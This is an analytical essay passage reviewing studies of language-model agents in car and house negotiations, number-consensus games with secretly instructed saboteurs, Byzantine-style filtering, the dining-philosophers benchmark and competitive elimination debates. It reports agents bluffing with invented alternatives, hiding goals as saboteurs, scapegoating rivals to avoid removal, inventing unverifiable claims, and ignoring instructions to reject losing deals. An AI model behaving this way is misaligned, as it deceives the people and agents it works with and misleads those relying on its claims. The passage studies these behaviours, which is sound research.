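A good negotiator concedes what matters little to it and demands what matters a lot. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a 2026 Salesforce study, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models do this. Two agents, both running Qwen3-235B, negotiated the purchase of a car on ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The researchers ran 100 trials under each of four conditions, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both.

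An agent's score for a deal ran from 0, for its worst feasible contract, to 1, for its ideal. Without the lists, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had a list, buyers averaged 0.719 and sellers 0.402. The sellers' loss is small enough to be chance, but the gain for buyers, who had no list, probably isn't.

Ignorance of the other side's wishes does not explain this. In their written reasoning, the models identified the partner's main priorities far better with a list than without one, although sellers were slower to mention them than buyers. To see how the agents used this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each revised offer moved towards what the agent thought its partner wanted, and how far it moved, on average, in the agent's own favour on the terms that mattered most to that agent. A well-made trade should score above zero on both measures.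 When agents moved towards their partners, their own gain was typically near zero or negative.

That measure is a little unfair because it looks only at the agent's own offer, so it misses any reward a seller receives in the buyer's next message after conceding. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. When sellers gave up their preferred model or interior, the average price was within $1,000 of the average when buyers gave way.

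The researchers then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. When both sides were informed, the contracts came no closer to an efficient division, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The rise may be chance, because in the plain setting, with neither lists nor a template, 13% of negotiations failed in one experiment and 5% in the other.

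The best sign of bargaining in a transcript is still an agent accepting one claim on condition that a colleague accepts an unrelated one. An inquirer sets conditions too, but they concern evidence. For example, it will accept a thickness of 8 millimetres if someone has calibrated the gauge. If a large model whose interests explicitly conflict with another agent's often concedes without getting anything in return, then the lack of conditional offers in the printed excerpts from the expert teams is only weak evidence that those agents were not bargaining.

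### The pull of the first number

In the 123 car deals that ended with a Sedan, the final price followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first figure mentioned. However, they did not assign the opening prices at random, so part of the link could have another cause. For example, agents that open low may also refuse to move later.

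An outcome that depends on the opening number is the least useful sign for telling bargaining from inquiry. In an inquiry, the first estimate may rest on good evidence, and the other agents should then move towards it. They may also move towards a worthless estimate out of carelessness, as the group that settled on 0.35 for the actress's nomination may have done. An experimenter could tell the agents that a random number generator had produced the opening number. If they still stayed close to it, respect for the evidence could not be the reason, but this would not show that they had made a deal.

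### Private limits and stakes

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models play both buyer and seller of a house in 100 negotiations each. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house had settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which leaves the seller no gain. Sellers played by three of the four models often disclosed their limit early, against instructions. Some agents bluffed instead, with o4-mini inventing an alternative to the deal in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people.

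Agents that want the right answer gain nothing by concealing information in this way. They do leave facts out, but usually because they don't see that the facts matter. If an agent in a supposed inquiry hid its limit or invented an alternative, that would be strong evidence of bargaining. But models that give away their limits in open negotiations may also do so in covert ones, so the absence of concealment wouldn't rule out bargaining.

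*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents respond to stakes that exist only in their instructions. The core of the study is 2,160 negotiations by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a supplier and a buyer must agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60, and only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two have ten rounds to reach a deal, and neither earns anything without one.

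The instructions also give each side a discount factor, which is the fraction of a profit's value that remains after each further round. At 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round is worth 81% of its face value, and at 0.4 only 16%. Fully rational parties should therefore settle quickly. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand should accept the first offer and one with low demand should make a counter-offer, so the reply reveals the buyer's secret level of demand. Averaged over both orders of play, rational play takes 1.25 rounds. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average.

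The discount factors accounted for about 90% of the variation in profit division that the experiment's factors could explain. Agents with nothing to gain or lose therefore divide a profit differently when their instructions describe different stakes, as the proposed test for bargaining between such agents requires. The test also needs a model that responds to stakes. Shah and colleagues varied the time pressure and each side's alternatives in six ways, and with a full description of the house GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 every time. If such a model concedes equally readily with and without a stake in a discussion, that may only show that it ignores stakes everywhere.

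Who gives way evidently depends partly on how a particular model behaves in a given role. When each model played both sides under the same instructions, buyers took on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also found that the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the three strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did. Some of the generosity in the chip game may well have been the same kind of miscalculation.

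### Pressure in the form of evidence

Negotiators make arguments as well as offers, and their arguments can be hard to distinguish from those made in joint inquiry. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents running Gemma3-12B, a small model, divide the space on a road, with one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human drivers. In each round, each agent claims a share, sends a message, and records a private target and note. If the claims add up to 1 or less, the agents have a deal. If they have no deal after five rounds, the program divides the road in proportion to the traffic.

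The agents reached agreement in 69.4% of 1,080 trials. Pairs told to be fair nearly always agreed, while pairs told to be aggressive agreed in about 30% of trials. Zhou and colleagues then had the same model label the attitude of every message, using "push" for an attempt to make the other side change its position.

| Reply to a push | Trials that ended in agreement | Trials that broke down |
|---|---|---|
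| Another push | 43% | 42% |
| A lower claim | 52% | 24% |
| A higher claim | 42% | 67% |

The attitude of the reply to a push therefore barely predicts whether the parties will agree. The numbers they claim are a better predictor, but almost by definition, because incompatible claims have to fall before they can fit on the road. The table covers only replies to pushes. In trials that broke down, agents also answered 49% of conciliatory messages with a push, whereas in trials that ended in agreement, the most common answer to a conciliatory message was another conciliatory message.

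The reasons an agent gives are an ambiguous sign of its aims. About 29% of the public messages labelled as evidence accompanied a private note labelled as pushing or dismissive. A 12-billion-parameter model assigned these labels, and Zhou and colleagues caution that private notes are not a direct view of an agent's aims. Still, an agent can cite safe following distances because they are relevant or because they help it hold out for a larger share, and the message may read the same in both cases.

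A gap between an agent's private figure and its public one is stronger evidence of bargaining. In one published trial between two agents told to be fair, the agent representing autonomous vehicles set itself a target of 0.65 but claimed 0.70, noting that it wanted to "create room for compromise". Two rounds later it had come down to 0.65, and the other agent accepted 0.35. An agent engaged in inquiry has no reason to inflate an estimate so that it can concede part of it later. Where agents first answer a question alone, an observer can look for this gap by comparing those answers with the positions they then defend.

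In a published trial between aggressive agents, the autonomous vehicles' agent lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.65 while the human drivers' agent raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.50, so the total stayed at 1.15 throughout. The human drivers' agent spoke second in each round. In the last round it could have claimed the 0.35 that the other side had left, but it claimed 0.50 and received only the fallback share of 0.22. In earlier private notes, it had described the other side's concessions as a stalling tactic. This looks like what Walton describes as a negotiation deteriorating into a quarrel, since the agent gave up part of its own share rather than accept a concession. But its instructions had called for assertiveness, and it may never have compared 0.35 with 0.22.

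### A middle option that nobody conceded

Agents with conflicting interests can also agree on a middle option without bargaining. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) shows how, using a computer simulation whose agents are simple programs rather than language models. They pass numbered arguments to one another and add up the arguments' weights.

Six agents choose between options A, B and C. If they knew all 90 arguments, three of them would value A at 1 + *d* and B at 1 − *d*, the other three would value A at 1 − *d* and B at 1 + *d*, and all six would value C at 1. The larger *d* is, the more their interests diverge. Each agent starts with only some of the arguments, so it may be wrong about which option suits it best. Advocates usually argue for the option they currently prefer. Diplomats do the same, but never argue for the option their listener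 likes least.

Each discussion ends when all six agents favour the same option, or when no further argument could lead them to agree. Stein and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions for each combination of style and divergence.

| Groups reaching consensus | Low divergence (*d* = 0.2) | High divergence (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests diverge strongly, most agents already know roughly what they want. Advocates then harden the disagreement, while diplomats share arguments for option C until, in many groups, everyone thinks it best. When interests are close, agents' first impressions are nearly random. Advocates for whichever option happens to be popular win over the rest, but diplomats can't, because they won't defend that option to an agent who likes it least, and the group often includes one. So a polite style does not always make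 agreement more likely.

Any consensus in this model depends on missing information, since fully informed agents would disagree. Stein and colleagues distinguish it from compromise and bargaining, in which people knowingly settle for something other than their first choice. Here each agent sincerely believes that the group has picked the option that is best for that agent. An observer who saw only the conflicting interests and the agreement on C would probably infer a bargain. Asking language-model agents separately for their final answers would help tell the two apart, as it would with the expert teams. An agent that prefers C only because it lacks information should still name C when asked alone, and change its mind only after reading the remaining arguments.

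## Groups that cannot settle on a number

Groups of agents can fail to agree even when their interests don't conflict. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked groups to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, with no expert to follow, no fact to find and no reward for one number over another. More than half of the groups failed, even when every agent was trying to reach agreement.

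### Any starting number will do

Each agent receives a random starting number. In every round, all the agents simultaneously propose a number, give two to four sentences of public reasoning, and write a private note to themselves for later. They then see the round's proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues call the outcome a *valid consensus* only if all the honest agents (those with no orders to sabotage the group) hold the same number and one of them started with it. A group that votes to stop in any other state has reached an invalid consensus, and one that finishes round 50 without enough votes has stalled.

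Suppose four agents start with 8, 20, 31 and 45, and all move to the average, 26. The group looks cooperative, but it fails because nobody started with 26. Although averaging is a sensible way to combine two gauge readings, it usually fails here, because the rounded average of four random starting numbers matches one of them only about one time in ten.

The agents could have agreed by all following the same simple rule. If everyone takes the lowest number, for example, they all hold 8 by the second round. But taking the highest number or the first agent's number would work equally well, so the agents have to choose the same rule. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports this difficulty in other games, where agents tend to treat whichever convention they have chosen as the natural one and often fail to agree on an ordering.

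The agents also had no clear warning against averages. Under their instructions, any agent's starting number was valid, and they would win if they all proposed the same number and voted to stop, but there was no statement that a new number would lose. The only hint was in the wording of the vote, where agents were asked whether the group had reached consensus "on a valid initial value". The program gave them a summary of the previous round rather than the full history, so in later rounds they may have been unable to check whether a number was one of the starting numbers. A group that had agreed on 26 might then have kept voting to continue and been recorded as a stall.

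### How often willing groups agreed

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models from 2025, in groups of four, eight or sixteen. The table covers 600 games without saboteurs.

| Games | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that saboteurs may exist | 59.1% |
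| Qwen3-14B, told that there are none | 75.4% |

Most failures were stalls. Averaging doesn't easily explain why larger groups did worse. Sixteen random numbers cover more of the range than four, so their rounded average is more likely to match one of the starting numbers, which it does about 28% of the time. Groups that always averaged would therefore have done better as they grew.

A likelier cause is that agents read a long list of proposals badly. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) examined choices between options when nothing favours either. Suppose one of two options leads by *m*, the difference between the two options' shares of the group. An agent then picks the leading option with probability

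½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Once everyone has chosen again, the expected lead is tanh(β*m*). If β is 2, a lead of 0.1 grows to about 0.2, but if β is 0.5 it shrinks to 0.05. Small leads therefore grow into agreement only when β is above 1. For a given model β falls as the group gets larger, and for Llama-3-70B it drops below 1 at about 50 agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this fall to perception, since the agent must turn a list of opinions into a count. Sixteen proposals spread over 51 possible numbers may be just as hard for a model of 8 billion parameters to take in.

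In the last two rows, the larger model's result was 16 points lower when the instructions mentioned saboteurs, and groups took twice as long to converge. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to the mere mention of saboteurs, but the instructions without it also assure the agents that everyone is honest, ask them to converge "cooperatively", and add "trust them!". Some of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than from suspicion in the other groups.

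### Adding saboteurs

In a further experiment, eight honest Qwen3-14B agents played with one to four others secretly instructed to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the group's success, and in some settings every game ran out of time. The groups seldom settled on an invalid number, and Berdoz and colleagues conclude that saboteurs do harm mainly by preventing a decision.

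That conclusion depends a good deal on the set-up. The saboteurs were told to prevent agreement, not to steer the others towards a particular number, so stalls are to be expected. The voting rule also helped them, because stopping required two thirds of all agents, including saboteurs. With eight honest agents and four saboteurs, that means eight votes, so if the saboteurs refuse, every honest agent must vote to stop. One line of the honest agents' instructions also required *all* agents to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while a saboteur dissented. In the teams with an expert, where a majority vote ended the discussion whatever the agents thought, a saboteur did little damage.

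### Stalling, sabotage and refusal to yield

The word "obstruction" covers at least three different things here.

Stalling can happen even when every agent is willing to agree. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) instructed some agents to be stubborn and others to be suggestible. Two suggestible agents could oscillate. If one holds 10 and the other 40, and both give way at once, they swap numbers and may swap back in the next round. When one of the pair was stubborn, the suggestible agent gradually moved to the stubborn one's number, so a pair may need a less accommodating member to reach agreement.

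*Sabotage* is disruption on instruction. The agent has a different goal from the rest of the group before the first message, and hides it.

*Refusal to yield* means that an agent could accept the others' choice and doesn't. The number game doesn't measure this, but Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, measured it in another game. A network of 36 agents must agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent sees only its neighbours' colours. It gets £0.20 if the whole network settles on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the whole network settles on the other, and nothing otherwise. A move counts as stubborn if the agent's colour differs from that of most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves ended in consensus less often (a correlation of −0.44). In one set of 30 games, where the instructions described the other players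 as human, agents running Qwen 2.5 72B never left their preferred colour.

Holding out can be a bargaining tactic. An agent that could secure agreement by yielding gains 5p if it holds out and the others give way, but loses 15p if they don't, so holding out pays only if the others are more than 75% likely to give way. An agent that refuses to yield for 50 rounds is either bargaining very badly or not bargaining.

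None of the three is clearly a dialectical shift. The number game is a kind of deliberation because the group needs a decision, but all the valid options are equally good, so there is nothing to deliberate about. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that theory alone does not predict which of several stable outcomes the players will reach, so they need a *focal point*, an option that stands out to all of them. Two agents that keep swapping 10 and 40 have not begun to negotiate, because neither asks for anything in return.

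When no agent has a stake in the number, one that insists on its own proposal of 31 isn't holding out for better terms either. The instructions require every agent to give reasons for its choice, even though there are none, so it may sound as if it is trying to persuade the others. Berdoz and colleagues did not classify the messages, so some groups may have started arguing without this showing in the results.

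A saboteur deceives the group, but it does not change the type of dialogue partway through, because it never joined the deliberation. Its deception starts in what Walton calls the opening stage. In the colour game, agents that refuse to yield may well be bargaining, but the payoffs gave them a reason to bargain from the start.

### Letting a filter do the agreeing

Computer scientists have studied since the early 1980s how machines can agree when some of them are faulty or malicious (*Byzantine*). A classical theorem covers *N* machines that can all message one another, *B* of them Byzantine. A procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested how far such results carry over to language models. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, again had to agree on a number from 0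 to 50. The agents saw only the previous round's proposals, did not vote, and played a fixed number of rounds. Agreement on any number counted, including an average.

By the theorem, fifteen honest agents should be able to cope with up to seven saboteurs. In practice, they often failed with two, and sometimes with none. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents will find it themselves. More time did not reliably help. Without saboteurs, groups agreed in 7 out of 10 games when they had 10 rounds, 8 when they had 20 and 9 when they had 30, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With six saboteurs, they never agreed, however many rounds they had.

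Anand and Pappas then had the program sort the proposals and drop the *f* lowest and *f* highest before the agents saw them. If *f* is 1 and the proposals are 8, 20, 31, 45 and 50, the agent sees only 20, 31 and 45. With *f* set to 6, all ten games ended in agreement in each condition they tried. Without this filter, 60% of games ended in agreement when there were no saboteurs, 30% when there were two and 20% when there were four.

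The first of those comparisons matters most here because there were no saboteurs to filter out. With *f* at 6, each agent sees only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, and these are nearly the same for everyone, so the filter itself produces most of the agreement. The saboteurs in this experiment also pushed towards the extremes, which the filter is designed to remove, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler saboteur could get past it.

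### Agreements that do not last

Some groups reach a majority and then switch to a different answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A program that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

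Their procedure, Aegean, returns an answer only after enough agents have supported it for β rounds in a row (this β is unrelated to the one above). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a group of three agents that needed two to support an answer scored 85% when β was 1 and about 98% when it was 2. Raising β further did not improve the score, and the time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 at β = 4.

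Ruan and colleagues also prove that successive answers from Aegean never get worse. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them, but their own test suggests otherwise. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% after it read solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that seldom revised its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 had been right 70% of the time, so Llama must sometimes have read a correct solution and still got the problem wrong.

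In an inquiry, a group makes progress when its majority breaks up because someone has found a mistake, and waiting an extra round is worth the time. The number game has no such mistakes to find, so an agent that leaves a number just as the others join it only delays the decision. A rule requiring two stable rounds would make stalls more likely.

### One round of messages or three

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested larger models on a problem that Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each then waits for a neighbour to release a second. A group counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, or if it runs out of time. This measure is strict because the philosophers could still put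 their forks down.

When the agents acted simultaneously and could not send messages, all five models deadlocked more often than a program that chose legal moves at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance.

| Agents | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% |
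| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let Gemini's agents exchange messages before each move. One round of messages left the deadlock rate at 86.7%. Three rounds brought it to 0%, and five rounds to 5%. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans before they have seen anyone else's. If all five intend to take the left fork, they learn of the clash just before they must act, and may all change their plans in the same way. With more rounds, they can keep responding to one another until their plans differ. In the three-round games, the agents carried out their stated plans 76.2% of the time.

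Extra talk doesn't always help, since the groups in the number game had up to 50 rounds of it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also brought deadlocks to 0% without any messages, by adding a rule to the instructions that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. The philosophers had lacked a shared rule about who gives way, which they needed because they start out alike and have to act differently. The agents in the number game also lack such a rule, though their task is to get from different numbers to a single one.

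Courtesy can also cause deadlock. When the philosophers acted one at a time, which should be easy, Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of games. In those games it chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, which never deadlocked in this setting.

### Small models or awkward rules

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that "current LLM-agent groups" cannot yet reliably reach agreement. A reader could object that they tested two small models under rules that make agreement unnecessarily hard.

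The choice of model matters. In the number game, increasing model size from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised the success rate from 15.8% to 67.4%. On the consensus task in *AgentsNet* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 1.00, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout score 0.69 and 0.67. The difference is larger still in the colour game, where Jones and colleagues report consensus in 71% of games for ChatGPT 5.6-sol and 7.6% for six older open models. The open models also played under conditions that ChatGPT did not, but in the six conditions they shared, ChatGPT reached consensus in 129 of 180 games and the open models in 2 of 1,080. Size alone does not explain these differences. When agents could message the whole network, Qwen 2.5 3B reached consensus in all 30 games and Qwen 2.5 72B in none.

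The rules also affect whether agents agree. In groups of fifteen, the 3-billion-parameter agents of Anand and Pappas agreed in 60% to 90% of games without saboteurs, whereas larger models in groups of sixteen agreed in 33.3% under the rules of Berdoz and colleagues. Anand and Pappas's game was easier because it had no vote, accepted any common number, and instructed agents to move towards the bulk of the proposals. Even ChatGPT 5.6-sol failed in all 30 colour games on a network of nine tight cliques where agents could not send messages. Agents that follow their neighbours in such a network can agree within each clique without ever agreeing across the whole network.

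In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents talked in pairs, with one naming a meaningless label and the other remembering it. Although the instructions never mentioned agreement, groups of 24, mixing large and small models from families such as GPT-5 and Claude 5, converged on one of three labels. Groups of 24 needed 14 to 19 times as many exchanges as groups of 3, but each agent spoke only about twice as many times. Only one agent changed its memory at a time, so two agents could not swap labels as suggestible agents swap numbers.

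The objection largely succeeds against the general conclusion, although DPBench shows that larger models also get stuck when they act simultaneously without a rule. Neither explanation requires the agents to have switched to another kind of dialogue. One could test this by replaying the number game with an added instruction to adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round, and keeping that number visible throughout. If the stalls disappeared, that would mean the agents had only lacked a rule. If some agents could repeat the rule correctly but still kept proposing their own numbers, refusal to yield would become a serious explanation, even though the agents have nothing at stake.

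## Debates with a winner: boasting, attacks and rising confidence

The agents in the number game had nothing to gain at one another's expense, and most of their failures occurred without open conflict. When researchers tell agents that only one of them can win, the agents boast, belittle one another's proposals and grow surer of victory as the debate goes on. This looks like eristic dialogue, but much depends on what the researchers told the agents to do.

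### One winner, and removal for the loser

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) made groups of agents compete over a task. The agents had neutral names and no personalities. In each round they read everything written so far and submitted their proposals simultaneously. Their instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is another's loss. The instructions said that the agent whose proposal an "Evaluator" adopted would win and that the losing agent "will be removed from the platform". They also made completing the task the first priority. For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary multi-agent debate with no contest.

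The groups of four consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models in mid-2025. Groups of ten added six more, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. There were three tasks. For BrowseComp-Plus, the agents answered questions with one correct answer that takes a lot of searching to find. For Researchy Questions, they wrote research proposals on open questions, and for Persuasion, they wrote short argumentative essays on social topics.

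An LLM judge scored each contribution from 0 to 4 on four behaviours:

- *puffery*, or grand claims that nobody can check;
- *incendiary tone*, or language meant to stir up fear, anger or urgency;
- *aggressiveness*, or belittling opponents and their ideas;
- *sycophancy*, here in the sense of flattering an authority or an audience.

The average of the four scores measures *over-competition*. For essays written by four agents in the contest, it is (1.80 + 1.62 + 1.17 + 0.13) / 4, or 1.18.

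| Task and group | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search questions** (accuracy) | | | |
| Four agents, no contest | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| Four agents, contest | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| Four agents, contest and fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Ten agents, contest | 0.23 | 58.0% | 0.11 |
| Ten agents, contest and fair judge | 0.10 | 5.0% | 0.03 |
| **Research proposals** (factuality) | | | |
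| Four agents, no contest | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| Four agents, contest | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| Four agents, contest and fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Ten agents, contest | 0.08 | 38.1% | 0.89 |
| Ten agents, contest and fair judge | 0.12 | 20.0% | 0.55 |
| **Essays** (factuality) | | | |
| Four agents, no contest | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| Four agents, contest | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| Four agents, contest and fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |
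| Ten agents, contest | 0.36 | 68.0% | 0.92 |
| Ten agents, contest and fair judge | 0.40 | 22.1% | 0.61 |

Factuality is the average rating of an answer's claims. A language model rated the claims by checking them against search results, and gave half marks for partly true ones. Topic shift is the share of cases in which the similarity between an agent's text and the topic changed significantly over the rounds.

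The contest more than quadrupled over-competition on both open-ended tasks, and it cut factuality by about half on the essays and by more on the proposals. Over-competition stayed very low on the search questions, which have right answers.

### What the judge counted as aggression

A score of 1.18 on a scale that runs to 4 is still low, but the average understates the change. It includes flattery, which became slightly rarer in the contest on all three tasks. With flattery excluded, the average for essays rises from 0.29 to 1.53 in the contest.

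Some of the behaviour behind these scores is legitimate criticism. Under the judge's rules, presenting an opponent's ideas as "incomplete or inferior" counts as aggressive, so an agent can also score by pointing out a real gap in a rival's plan. In the published example of aggressiveness, an agent insults its rivals' privacy plans as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". But it also objects that one plan, a tax, assumes companies won't relocate to privacy havens, which an agent engaged in joint inquiry could point out more politely.

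The example of incendiary tone is an essay titled "Why Blocking Cultured Meat Sales is a Crime Against Our Future". It attacks bureaucrats and cautious politicians, but none of the other agents. Since the task was to write an argumentative essay, the tone is overheated persuasion aimed at a reader.

Puffery best fits the idea of a contest. In the published example, an agent promises free software that makes any application ten times faster while adding "military-grade encryption". No such software exists, and made-up claims like this probably account for much of the fall in factuality. On the research proposals, puffery rose from 0.74 to 2.62, the highest score on any task.

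### Calmer, but less accurate

Some results fit the description of a destructive quarrel less well. On the research proposals, topic shift fell from 25.4% to 17.5% when the contest began, although boasting and attacks increased sharply. On the search questions, groups of ten agents strayed from the topic more often than groups of four but scored lower for over-competition. The measure of topic shift is also rough. An agent that answers its rivals' arguments will drift away from the wording of the topic even if every answer is relevant. As printed, the formula also counts any significant trend in similarity, including a rise, although Ma and colleagues describe topic shift as a decline.

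Accuracy on the search questions fell only from 0.24 to 0.20, and it was 0.23 in the ten-agent contest. Without margins of error, we can't tell whether the contest reduced accuracy on these questions.

The fair judge was an extra agent that scored every proposal on stated criteria after each round and listed its drawbacks. Over-competition fell on all three tasks, and the agents mostly stopped straying. Factuality partly recovered but stayed below its level in debates without a contest. But accuracy on the search questions dropped by half or more, to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculation that a hard search requires. Their accuracy measure may also have contributed, because it counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, which favours an agent that names several candidates. The judge also had to estimate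 each answer's accuracy itself and gave marks for confidence, so it could have approved a confident wrong answer.

The reason the judge had a calming effect is not obvious either. In the basic contest, the agents knew that an Evaluator would choose a winner but had to guess its criteria, whereas the fair judge told them its criteria. When Ma and colleagues instead used a judge that favoured one agent whatever it wrote, flattery increased while attacks and alarmist language declined. The agents seem to adapt what they write to whoever they think will choose the winner.

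### Voting one another out

In another version, the agents themselves voted for the worst proposal in each round and eliminated its author. Over-competition was 0.59 on the proposals and 0.70 on the essays, about the same as with the fair judge. Agents that saw others eliminated therefore boasted less than agents that had only read a warning about removal, which is unexpected if fear of removal drives the boasting.

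The agents' explanations for their votes come closest in the study to showing how a discussion changes as it goes on. An LLM judge scored them for the desire to win and for scapegoating, which means voting to protect oneself rather than because the proposal was bad. Over three rounds, the desire to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80 on the essays and from 0.09 to 0.97 on the proposals. Scapegoating rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on the essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 on the proposals. Aggressiveness was already above 1.3 in the first round and increased much less.

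Elimination itself could produce this pattern. By the third round, only two of the four agents remain, so each has to vote against either its rival or itself. The group of voters also changes between rounds. On the research proposals, Claude Opus 4 was eliminated in the first round every time, so the later scores cover only the other three models.

Afterwards, Ma and colleagues asked the agents whether the rules or their own strategy was to blame for their over-competing. Each agent answered once as a supposed winner and once as a supposed loser. As losers in groups of four, o3 and Grok 4 blamed the rules 86% to 88% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 blamed themselves at least 98% of the time. These answers are a weak guide to the real cause, since o3 always accepted its punishment in groups of four but named someone more deserving 98.7% of the time in groups of ten.

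### Both sides expect to win

Because boasting is public, it is weak evidence of what an agent expects to happen. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked debaters for a private estimate of their chance of winning after each speech. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, debated six policy motions in pairs, defending assigned sides. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The study used four designs, with 60 debates each.

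| Design | Average after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model, told so | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Two debaters who each say 83.3% add up to 166.6%. Such a pair has an average Brier score, the penalty for forecasts described earlier, of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for a pair at the opening averages and 0.25 for a pair that says 50%. The debaters would therefore have forecast better by keeping their opening estimates.

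Bias in the judging panel would not explain the debaters' overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen had language models judge the debates between different models, the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. Debaters who foresaw this should have put their chance of winning at about 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, which still averages 50%.

The researchers call it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%. That is slightly too strong, because neither debater had seen the other's latest speech when it gave its estimate, and two people with different information can both have good reason to be confident. But this can't happen very often if the debaters are well calibrated. Suppose both estimates are above 75% in a share *q* of debates and only one is in a share *s*. There are then an average of 2*q* + *s* high estimates per debate, of which at most *q* + *s* can come true,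 since only one side wins when both are high. Good calibration means that at least three quarters of the high estimates come true, which requires *s* to be at least 2*q*. Since *q* + *s* cannot exceed 1, *q* cannot exceed one third. In debates between different models, the share with both estimates above 75% was nearly twice that limit.

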